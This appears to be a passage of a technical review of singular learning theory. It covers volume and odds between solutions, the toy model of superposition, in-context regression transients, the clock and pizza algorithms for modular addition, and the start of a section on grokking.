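Experiments on two small models come close to a mechanism-level test, because researchers can list the competing solutions in advance and recognize each one when it appears. The predictions come from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many weight settings give the same outputs. The theory summarizes the low-loss volume around a solution in a single number, which it uses to calculate the odds between solutions. In both models, however, the competing solutions don't fit the data equally well, so the results test how learning trades accuracy against volume, not which solution it reaches when losses are equal.

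### How fast low-loss volume shrinks

The losses x² + y² and x²y² both depend on two weights, x and y, each between −1 and 1. The first loss is a bowl with one best point. The second is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its best settings form a cross. The table shows how much of the square of possible weights has a loss below a tolerance ε in each case.

| Tolerance ε | Share for x² + y² | Share for x²y² |
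|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

For the bowl, the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the region 100 times smaller. For the cross, the area is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), and the same change shrinks it only six- or sevenfold here. Both follow the general law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

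as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) applies this law to the neighbourhood of one particular minimum, which gives the local learning coefficient, or LLC.

An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so one can think of twice the LLC as an effective number of weights. In simple cases, each direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss lowers the LLC by 1/2. Levine (2026) gives an example of such freedom in *Math for AI Safety*. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding unit doesn't affect the network's output, so the weights feeding that unit can take any value.

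The LLC describes only how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases, so a lower LLC guarantees more volume only once the tolerance is small enough. For example, at a tolerance of 0.01, the shallow bowl (x² + y²)/100 fills 79% of the square, more than the cross does, even though the bowl's LLC is higher. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the bowl fills 0.79% and the cross fills 5.6%.

### From volume to odds

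The earlier version of Bayesian sampling discarded any weights that made a training error. Singular learning theory uses a graded version, which multiplies the prior density of each weight setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the data. Integrating this product over a region gives the region's unnormalized posterior probability. The negative logarithm of that integral is the region's free energy F, so a lower free energy means a higher probability.

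Suppose the lowest loss in the region is L. Every weight setting there carries a factor of at most e^(−nL). Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their weight, and the settings that remain have a volume of roughly n^(−λ). The region's total is therefore about e^(−nL) n^(−λ), which gives the free-energy formula:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe's theorem makes this precise for large n, with a further term −(m − 1) log log n and a remainder that stays bounded. For two solutions A and B, subtracting the free energies gives the odds:

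log [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

When the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the solution with the lower LLC becomes relatively more probable as n grows. When the losses differ, the more probable solution can change with n, because the loss term grows in proportion to n while the complexity term grows only with log n. Suppose A has loss 0.10 and LLC 2, and B has loss 0.05 and LLC 7. The log odds for A are then 5 log n − 0.05n. With 100 examples, A is about 67 million times more probable than B. They are equally probable at n = 647, and with 1,000 examples B is about 5 million times more probable than A.

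This calculation drops the multiplicity and all constant terms, which include the prior density around each solution and the constant c from the volume law. If the dropped terms raise B's free energy by 5 units relative to A's, the switch moves from 647 to 764. Murfet and Troiani warn that terms of every order can compete. The formula also contains no learning rate, starting point or barrier between A and B.

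### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a small network from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. It can work here because only one of the six inputs is non-zero in each example.

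The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The six columns of W are arrows in a plane, one for each input, and b contains six biases, for 18 parameters in all. To rebuild an input, the network projects the stored point onto that input's arrow, adds the bias and replaces a negative result with zero. Negative biases can therefore remove interference between neighbouring arrows.

Chen and colleagues proved that several arrangements in which the arrows form regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. They calculated the exact LLCs of three of these arrangements.

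| Solution | What happens to the sixth input | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | The network always outputs 0 for it | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a guess | The network always outputs its average, 1/12 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | It gets its own arrow | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Each of these LLCs is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, which leaves 17 of the hexagon's 18 directions and an LLC of 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

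The posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The last term comes from the Gaussian prior, which makes the hexagon's longer arrows and larger biases less probable. The solution is n = 601. Without the prior term, n would be about 445, so the LLC alone would have given a much earlier switch.

To check the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using ten datasets at each sample size. They classified each sampled network by the number of corners its arrows formed and the number of positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons among the samples between n = 600 and n = 700. This is a quantitative success for the theory, since the LLCs were derived in advance, not fitted. Below n = 400 the classification became unreliable, so agreement there is only weak evidence for the theory.

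### Where SGD took another route

Chen and colleagues then trained the same model with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs started near a high-loss square arrangement, which made transitions easier to observe, although most of these runs had none. Another 400 runs started from posterior samples for n = 100. The loss curves consisted mostly of plateaus at the losses of known polygons. During transitions, the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose, as in the Bayesian sequence.

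The two sequences differ after the pentagon. With n = 1,000 examples, the formula makes the hexagon about 1,700 times more probable than the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from one to the other. They did see it move from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a guess, even though the formula makes the plain pentagon about 30 times more probable at that sample size. That order reverses only near n = 1,600.

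A likely reason is that the hexagon is harder for training to reach. Adding a guess mainly changes one bias, whereas forming a hexagon requires the other arrows to shift to make room for a sixth. Chen and colleagues note that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. Alternatively, the move to the hexagon might be possible but very unlikely at each step.

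They therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The reverse need not hold. The transitions they observed fit the hypothesis, except for two between highly degenerate squares, where the fit depends on small errors in the LLCs and constants. Even if the hypothesis is true, it only limits which transitions training can make. It doesn't determine which of these will happen, or when.

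### Memorizing tasks or learning a rule

The second model is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It reads a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where each y is t · x plus noise. The vector t, called the task, has eight components and stays fixed within a sequence. The network must predict each y from the earlier pairs without changing its weights, which is an example of in-context learning.

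Training draws t from a fixed list of M tasks. The network can exploit this in two ways. It can memorize the list and estimate t as a weighted average of the known tasks, giving task t_m the weight

exp(−(sum of squared errors of t_m so far)/2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance. Or it can use ridge regression, a general rule that works for any task:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

Here X and Y hold the pairs seen so far. For any finite M, the memorizing solution has the lower loss on the training tasks. The gap shrinks as M grows, because a long enough list of tasks approximates the distribution it came from. On new tasks, the general rule is better.

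Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps, with M from 1 to 32,768 tasks and with unlimited tasks. Networks with at most 128 tasks ended close to the memorizing solution, and those with at least 362 ended close to ridge regression. Networks with 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose, reaching its minimum after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and after 14,700 steps with 128.

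Carroll and colleagues explain this with the odds formula, treating more training as if it were more data. With few tasks, memorizing has the lower loss and the lower LLC, so the network learns to memorize directly. With an intermediate number, memorizing still has the lower loss but has the higher LLC, so the formula favors ridge regression at first and memorizing later. With many tasks, the difference in loss is so small and the difference in LLC so large that the switch to memorizing should come very late.

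The measurements partly support this account. The estimated LLC of networks that ended up memorizing rose with M, and it passed that of ridge regression near the value of M at which the transient behaviour began. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32, which may mean that the networks only partly implemented the memorizing solution. Carroll and colleagues used the formula to predict the pattern of transitions, but not the training step at which each would occur.

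The theory also predicts that networks should always end up memorizing, yet those above the threshold kept using ridge regression throughout training. Training may have been too short, although near the threshold the loss on new tasks reached its minimum after fewer than 30,000 of the 150,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues also consider limited capacity, a loss of the ability to learn, and a difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as possible explanations, but they leave the question open.

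### Predicting the switch from outputs

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the same trade-off into a numerical model. They studied linear regression, a classification task and a task called Balls & Urns, in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. In all three, they treated the network's prediction as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds for memorizing are

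η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is how much lower the loss is for the memorizing predictor. The last term is the difference between the predictors' complexity penalties. Each penalty is K^β, where K is the predictor's complexity, measured as the smallest size to which standard compression programs reduce its code and data. The factor N^(1−α) reflects the diminishing returns of further training.

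Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to outputs from some combinations of training time and task diversity, then tested the model on others. Across 72 sets of results with different architectures and task settings, the average R² was 0.97 for linear regression, where 1 is a perfect fit. The average agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for Balls & Urns. Setting η to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

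N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

In Balls & Urns, this time grew superlinearly with the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two transitions departed from the predicted curve. Even with many tasks, the networks drifted slowly towards memorizing, which suggests that some apparent thresholds are only very long delays, at least on that task.

These results are much more precise than those of Carroll and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about volume. K measures program length, not low-loss volume, and the strength of the penalty on K comes from the fit. Wider networks needed a smaller β, so the penalty depends on the network as well as the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues also didn't examine the weights. Their model predicts which of the two predictors a network's outputs resemble, but different internal algorithms could produce the same outputs.

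The difference in loss also limits both studies. Any method that keeps lowering the training loss will tend to end at memorization, whatever the volumes are. The complexity term is needed to explain why the less accurate rule comes first, but speed of learning could explain that too. Carroll and colleagues cite a model by Nguyen and Reddy in which networks acquire in-context learning faster than they memorize answers. Neither experiment tested two solutions with equal loss, for which ΔL would be zero and Wurgaft and colleagues' odds would stay constant throughout training.

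### Growing data or longer training

The main objection to applying this theory to neural networks is that its theorems describe a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, whereas SGD follows one path through weight space. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that SGD need not find the most probable weights. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) states that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to SGD is only a conjecture.

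Levine points out that the LLC is defined at a minimum, while plateaus in training can occur at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions. The volume of nearby weights with a loss below the saddle's loss plus ε does not shrink to zero as ε does, so the definition fails. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that networks with non-analytic activations would need a separate theory. ReLU is one such activation because it has a kink at zero.

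One pragmatic reply is to model the optimizer as a Bayesian learner, derive predictions, and test them on networks trained in the usual way, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) do in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They predicted that the effect of one training example on another could change sign during training. In a small linear network, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it once the network was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without particular examples confirmed the pattern. They could also derive the pattern from the network's training dynamics, so the result shows that the method works in this case but not that SGD is Bayesian.

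Chen and colleagues instead base their explanation on the shape of the loss. Critical points guide any process that moves downhill, so the same polygons appear in the posterior and in training. This explains why the two share solutions, but not why those solutions should appear in the same order.

Other researchers change the theory to fit SGD. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimizes

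F = U − TS

Here U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the weights (how widely they are spread), and T is the temperature, which rises with the learning rate. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's correction for accessibility goes further, since it would allow for a hexagon that has most of the posterior probability but is hard to reach. Predicting such a case would require measuring accessibility as well as the LLC.

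### The reliability of LLC estimates

Exact LLCs like those of the polygons are rare. For larger networks, researchers usually estimate the coefficient from

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of nearby weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here β sets the temperature of the sampling and is unrelated to the β in Wurgaft and colleagues' model. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) samples the nearby weights, with an added spring-like force that pulls them back towards the trained solution. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to the estimate and a flat direction adds nothing, so a loss of x² + y² gives the correct value of 1.

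The estimate depends on the strength of the spring. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the sampler needs enough room to cover the minimum without reaching neighbouring ones. When *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* varied only the sampler's settings on a single trained model, the estimated LLC changed systematically. Researchers can therefore meaningfully compare LLC estimates only if they were made with the same settings, including when they use them to study grokking or steer training.

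The sampler can fail even with fixed settings. Chen and colleagues obtained negative LLCs for some highly degenerate polygons, although the true coefficient cannot be negative. The estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. In Carroll and colleagues' study, a standard test indicated that most sampling runs were far from converged. They disregarded this result because the averages drifted by less than 2% for 22 of the 25 training checkpoints examined. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that ordinary SGLD can give plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning signs. A version that adapts its step size for each weight fails visibly when the steps are too large.

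One way to calibrate the estimates is to test them on small models where the exact learning coefficient is known. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the losses u² and u²v², with random noise added to each measured loss. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. In some of the paper's networks, which reuse the same two weights in every layer, adding layers lowered the coefficient.

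Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so estimates of it can only be checked indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates for Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights with how far the models could be compressed before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress. When the models were compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to rank networks by complexity. Predicting the odds between two solutions requires more accuracy, because an error of 1 in the difference between their LLCs changes the odds by a factor of n.

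## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms

The competing solutions in the two small models had different losses. Modular addition comes closer to a comparison of solutions with equal loss, because small networks can solve it perfectly with at least two algorithms that researchers have worked out in detail. The task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and give the remainder when the sum is divided by p.

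Nanda and colleagues worked out the first algorithm in 2023 by reverse-engineering a small transformer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named it the clock and found that similar networks often use a second algorithm, the pizza. They set p to 59, which gives 3,481 pairs of numbers. They trained each network on 80% of the pairs and kept only the networks that got all the remaining pairs right.

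### The two algorithms step by step

A network that adds this way first turns each number into a list of learned values, its embedding. After training, the embeddings often trace circles. On one such circle, the position of a is

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With k = 1, the numbers sit in their usual order, as on a clock face. With k = 17, adding 1 moves you 17/59 of the way round the circle. The network then computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer c and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

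The clock algorithm adds the two angles.

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the position of the sum:

   cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

   sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

3. Compare that position with the position of each candidate c. The logit is

   Q_clock = cos(w(a + b − c))

   which is largest when c is the correct answer.

Step 2 multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention layer can do this because it takes a weighted average of the information at different positions. This multiplies the information at each position by a weight, and both depend on the input.

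The pizza algorithm needs no multiplication.

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint is

   cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

   All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza.
3. Double the midpoint's angle, which is only half of what the answer requires. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which is never off by more than about 0.17, does this with absolute values. Applied to the midpoint's two coordinates, it gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)). Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the matching sine.
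4. Compare the result with each candidate c. The logit is

   Q_pizza = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but trained networks use more. In one network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found that 44 hidden units handled a single circle and that the units' combined output closely followed cos 2t. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that, for the transformers, Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling step only by running every input through the layer and had not explained how the layer's units produce the result.

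### Two pairs with the same sum

The pairs (10, 14) and (27, 56) both sum to 24 modulo 59. On the circle with k = 1, 10 and 14 are close together, so their midpoint lies near the rim and the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is 0.98. 27 and 56 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint lies near the centre, where all the slices meet, and the factor is 0.03. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 for both pairs, while the pizza algorithm gives it 0.98 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

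With a single frequency, even the clock barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours. The wrong answer 25 gets a logit of cos(2π/59), or 0.994, which is only 0.006 below the correct answer's. Adding the logits from several circles helps because answers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another. It also helps the pizza with nearly opposite pairs, because these pairs also vary from circle to circle.

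Zhong and colleagues' main example of a pizza network relied on the circles for k = 3, 17 and 44. If the network weighted these circles equally, the formulas would give the results below, where the lead is the correct answer's total logit minus the highest total logit for any wrong answer.

| Pair | Factor at k = 3 | Factor at k = 17 | Factor at k = 44 | Pizza's lead | Clock's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
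| (10, 14) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| (27, 56) | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.06 |

The trained pizza network also depended on several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. Their main clock network reached 100% with three. The pizza network had also learned three "accompanying" circles, whose logits follow −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). This expression helps most when a and b are opposite each other on the original circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. With all six circles, the network reached 100%.

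Both algorithms are perfectly accurate, but their losses can differ because cross-entropy also depends on how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. If a network multiplies all the logits in this example by 20, the strongest wrong answer on the pair (27, 56) adds about 0.02 to the pizza algorithm's loss and less than a billionth to the clock algorithm's.

### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

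Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to classify networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding of a and its gradient with respect to the embedding of b. A pizza network first adds the embeddings, so the same change to either one has the same effect and the similarity is close to 1. In a clock network, the effect of changing a is multiplied by a quantity that depends on b, so the two gradients generally differ.

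Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It is the typical spread of that logit among input pairs (a, b) with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. If the difference determines the logit, as in the pizza formula, the ratio is close to 0.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
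| Ordinary attention (clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The two networks in the table have the same design except that the first one's attention weights are fixed and equal. Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the logits' variance and the clock formula about 75%.

### How attention and width change the outcome

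To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers at random attention rates, where 0 means constant attention, 1 means ordinary attention, and values in between blend the two. They first used a width of 128, then widths from 32 to 512.

Low attention rates mostly produced pizzas and high rates mostly produced clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher attention rates in wider networks, which suggested that a wide enough network might learn a pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues tried this at a width of 1,024 and, after several attempts, got a pizza with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

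These plots include only networks whose embeddings pass a strict test for circles. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34.31% passed with one layer, 9.95% with two, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms behind these shapes for later work. A prediction that covers only clocks and pizzas would leave out most of the successful networks.

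Zhong and colleagues don't report how many networks they trained, and in the main experiments both the attention rate and the seed changed from run to run. The plots therefore can't show how often each algorithm appears across seeds at one fixed setting.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, provide better evidence about seeds. They trained networks with constant attention, with ordinary attention, and with no attention. The networks without attention were of two kinds, one that adds the embeddings of a and b and one that places them side by side. The appendix reports 703 networks of each kind, but the main text describes 703 in all. On Zhong and colleagues' two measurements, the networks that add embeddings clustered at the pizza end, and those that place them side by side clustered at the opposite end. Networks with ordinary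 attention were spread widely between the two and overlapped with the constant-attention networks. Knowing the architecture therefore isn't enough to predict a particular run's scores.

### Architecture as the explanation

Zhong and colleagues explain their results by the operations that each part of the network can easily compute. Attention makes it easy to multiply, which favours the clock algorithm, and ReLU layers make it easy to take absolute values, which favours the pizza algorithm. Widening the network makes the ReLU layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. This accounts for the direction of both trends.

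A volume account could also predict the same two trends, because changing the attention rate or the width changes the parameter-function map and, with it, the volume of every solution. Nobody has calculated whether it does. Training one architecture at several learning rates would help to separate the explanations.

In a network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded as the network became a clock. The free-energy formula would allow this order if the pizza had a higher loss and a lower LLC than the clock. Alternatively, gradient descent may simply learn the pizza faster.

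### Margin maximization

Morwani and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training favours solutions with a large margin. The margin is the difference between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, for weights of a given size. They proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, the solution with the largest margin uses every available frequency. For p = 59 there are 29, since k and 59 − k describe the same circle in opposite directions. Their proof uses an unusual measure of weight size instead of the one in ordinary weight decay.

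McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number learn about p/2 frequencies, as predicted. Adding another hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces this to a handful, contrary to the prediction, and the researchers don't know why.

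They did prove that a handful can be enough. If a network adds m randomly chosen frequencies with equal weight, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 log p − 2 log(2 − 2ρ)] / [log(π/δ) − 1]

For p = 59, five frequencies give a 90% chance of a lead above 0.5, and for a modulus ten times larger, seven give a 90% chance of a lead above 0.7. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of p, and so did the number that networks learned in experiments.

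These results concern how many frequencies a network uses, not whether it multiplies or averages. The three-frequency example doesn't show whether margin maximization favours the clock or the pizza, because the margin depends on both the smallest lead and how large the weights must be to produce those logits. The clock's smallest lead is larger than the pizza's, which favours the clock, but the example doesn't account for the size of the weights.

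### Frequencies that compete from their starting values

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the outcome to the starting weights. The network it studies has one hidden layer and no attention. It adds its two inputs before the nonlinear step, and each hidden unit's contribution contains the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2), so the network's method resembles the pizza algorithm. After the network was trained with ReLU, replacing ReLU with |x| or x² kept accuracy perfect, but replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, which supports the role of absolute values.

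At the start of training, each hidden unit's weights are a random mixture of all the frequencies. For one frequency in one unit, let α be its strength in the incoming weights, β its strength in the outgoing weights, and D the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. While the weights are small, gradient descent on all p² pairs approximately follows

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

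Other frequencies and other units don't appear in these equations, so each frequency grows independently. A well-aligned frequency grows faster, and its growth speeds up as it gets stronger. If two frequencies are perfectly aligned, with α = √2β, and one starts 20% stronger, it is 3 times as strong as the other when it has grown tenfold and 21 times as strong when it has grown a hundredfold.

He et al. proved that if all frequencies in a unit start with the same strength, the one with the smallest initial mismatch comes to dominate. The proof assumes squared activations and very small starting weights. In their ReLU experiments with p = 23, every trained unit ended up with a single frequency.

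The starting weights predict which frequency will dominate in a given unit, but volume cannot. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero k modulo p turns frequency 1 into frequency k. This only reorders the network's input and output units, and it leaves the full set of sums unchanged. Reordering the units doesn't change the initialization distribution either, so every frequency has exactly the same low-loss volume. Volume therefore predicts only that all frequencies are equally common across seeds.

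A composite modulus would allow a better test, because this symmetry would no longer connect all the frequencies, so their volumes could differ. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained modulo 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that divide 66. Researchers could measure whether those frequencies also have more volume.

The competition account also has limits. In He and colleagues' wide networks, each of the 11 frequencies survived in at least one unit, so competition determined which frequency each unit learned but not which frequencies the whole network used. Because the network had no attention, it also can't be used to determine when a clock would be learned instead of a pizza. He and colleagues also showed that, for small weights, lowering the loss is nearly the same as raising the average margin over all pairs. Margin maximization and frequency competition may therefore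 describe the same early stage of training in different terms.

### The missing volume measurement

No one appears to have published a measurement comparing the low-loss volumes or LLCs of the clock and pizza algorithms. Existing LLC studies of modular addition instead compare networks that generalize with networks that memorize.

The most relevant theory is in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, which derives LLC formulas for networks with one hidden layer of squared activations. For a generalizing solution with K hidden units and no special structure, the formula is

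λ = K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 59, each hidden unit adds 88 to the LLC. The estimated LLC of trained networks rose in proportion to both K and p. The formula depends only on the number of units and the modulus, so two solutions with the same number of distinct units get the same value even if they combine a and b differently. The exception is when one of them has special structure that lowers its LLC. These networks have no attention layer, so the result doesn't carry over to Zhong and colleagues' transformers.

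A direct comparison would need clocks and pizzas from the same architecture, including the same attention rate. At an attention rate of 0, some of the attention layer's weights have no effect on the output, which adds volume unrelated to the algorithm. Settings near the boundary would be the most useful because both algorithms appear there.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. A prime modulus has no smaller factors, but a hidden unit with frequency k can still respond to a group of answers that lie close together on circle k. Units with other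 frequencies respond to other groups, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap.

In this account, a first-layer unit in either kind of transformer receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts. McCracken and colleagues replaced units in trained networks with fitted waves and often kept perfect accuracy, across many training settings. In the deeper layers of transformers, the fit also needed waves in a + b.

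Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the shape these signals trace. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the signals for one frequency fill a flat disc, as the pizza's midpoints do. If the shifts vary independently, the signals lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. The signals from a clock that had already added the angles would lie on a circle. The researchers downloaded one clock network and one pizza network from Zhong and colleagues and found a disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

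This is strong evidence that the clock network doesn't finish adding the angles in its attention layer, but weaker evidence that the two networks are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far apart groups of networks were. Networks with constant and ordinary attention were only 0.03 apart when compared by the position of each unit's strongest response, and each group was at least 0.17 from the networks that keep the embeddings separate. However, the constant and ordinary attention networks were 0.78 apart when compared by gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that a few first-layer units in networks with ordinary attention carry a wave in a + b, so attention performs some multiplication.

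Whether these networks use one algorithm or two depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms, and so does what volume would have to predict.

| Basis for telling algorithms apart | Constant and ordinary attention | What volume would have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups of answers | Same algorithm | Nothing, since there is only one |
| Shape of the first-layer signals | Usually a disc in both | Disc or torus |
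| Gradients and logits | Different on average, with overlap | Clock or pizza |
| Frequencies used | Vary from run to run | Which set of frequencies |

Counting two algorithms as one adds their volumes, so a coarse definition can turn an uncertain outcome into a certain one without improving the theory. A very fine definition can leave the outcome uncertain. With p = 59, for example, there are 3,654 possible sets of three frequencies. By the symmetry described above, they fall into 126 families of 29 sets. All the sets in a family have equal volume, so volume could at best indicate that one family is more likely than another.

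The distinction between clock and pizza lies between these extremes, but the boundary is partly a matter of choice. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. They describe a distance irrelevance of up to 0.4 as typical of a pizza, but used a cutoff of 0.6 in their plots. A network that scores 0.5 is a clock if the cutoff is 0.4 but a pizza if it is 0.6, so the cutoff determines which algorithm its volume counts towards.

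## Grokking: weight decay and circuit efficiency against volume

Small networks often learn modular addition in two stages. They first memorize the training pairs, reaching perfect training accuracy while test accuracy stays near chance. Much later, test accuracy rises abruptly. This delayed rise is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2021. Grokking is useful for testing the volume hypothesis because a single run produces two solutions that both fit the training data, and test accuracy alone distinguishes them.

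### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the second stage to weight decay. With weight decay of strength α, training minimizes

loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of their summed squares. Once a circuit gets every training example right, multiplying its logits by a constant above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing one, training can lower the total further by strengthening the first and weakening the second, even though both already fit the data.

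The generalizing circuit must also be slower to learn, because efficiency alone would not produce a delay. Varma and colleagues simulated this with two fixed lookup tables that represented the circuits, and gradient descent learned only how strongly to use each. With a slow but efficient generalizer, the memorizer dominated at first and the generalizer later replaced it. When they made the generalizer less efficient, it never grew, and when both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, but real networks might grok for other reasons.

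### Where the two circuits cross

A memorizing circuit has to store each new training example, while a generalizing circuit already predicts it correctly. The parameter norm that the memorizing circuit needs should therefore rise with the size of the training set, while the norm that the generalizing circuit needs should stay the same. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

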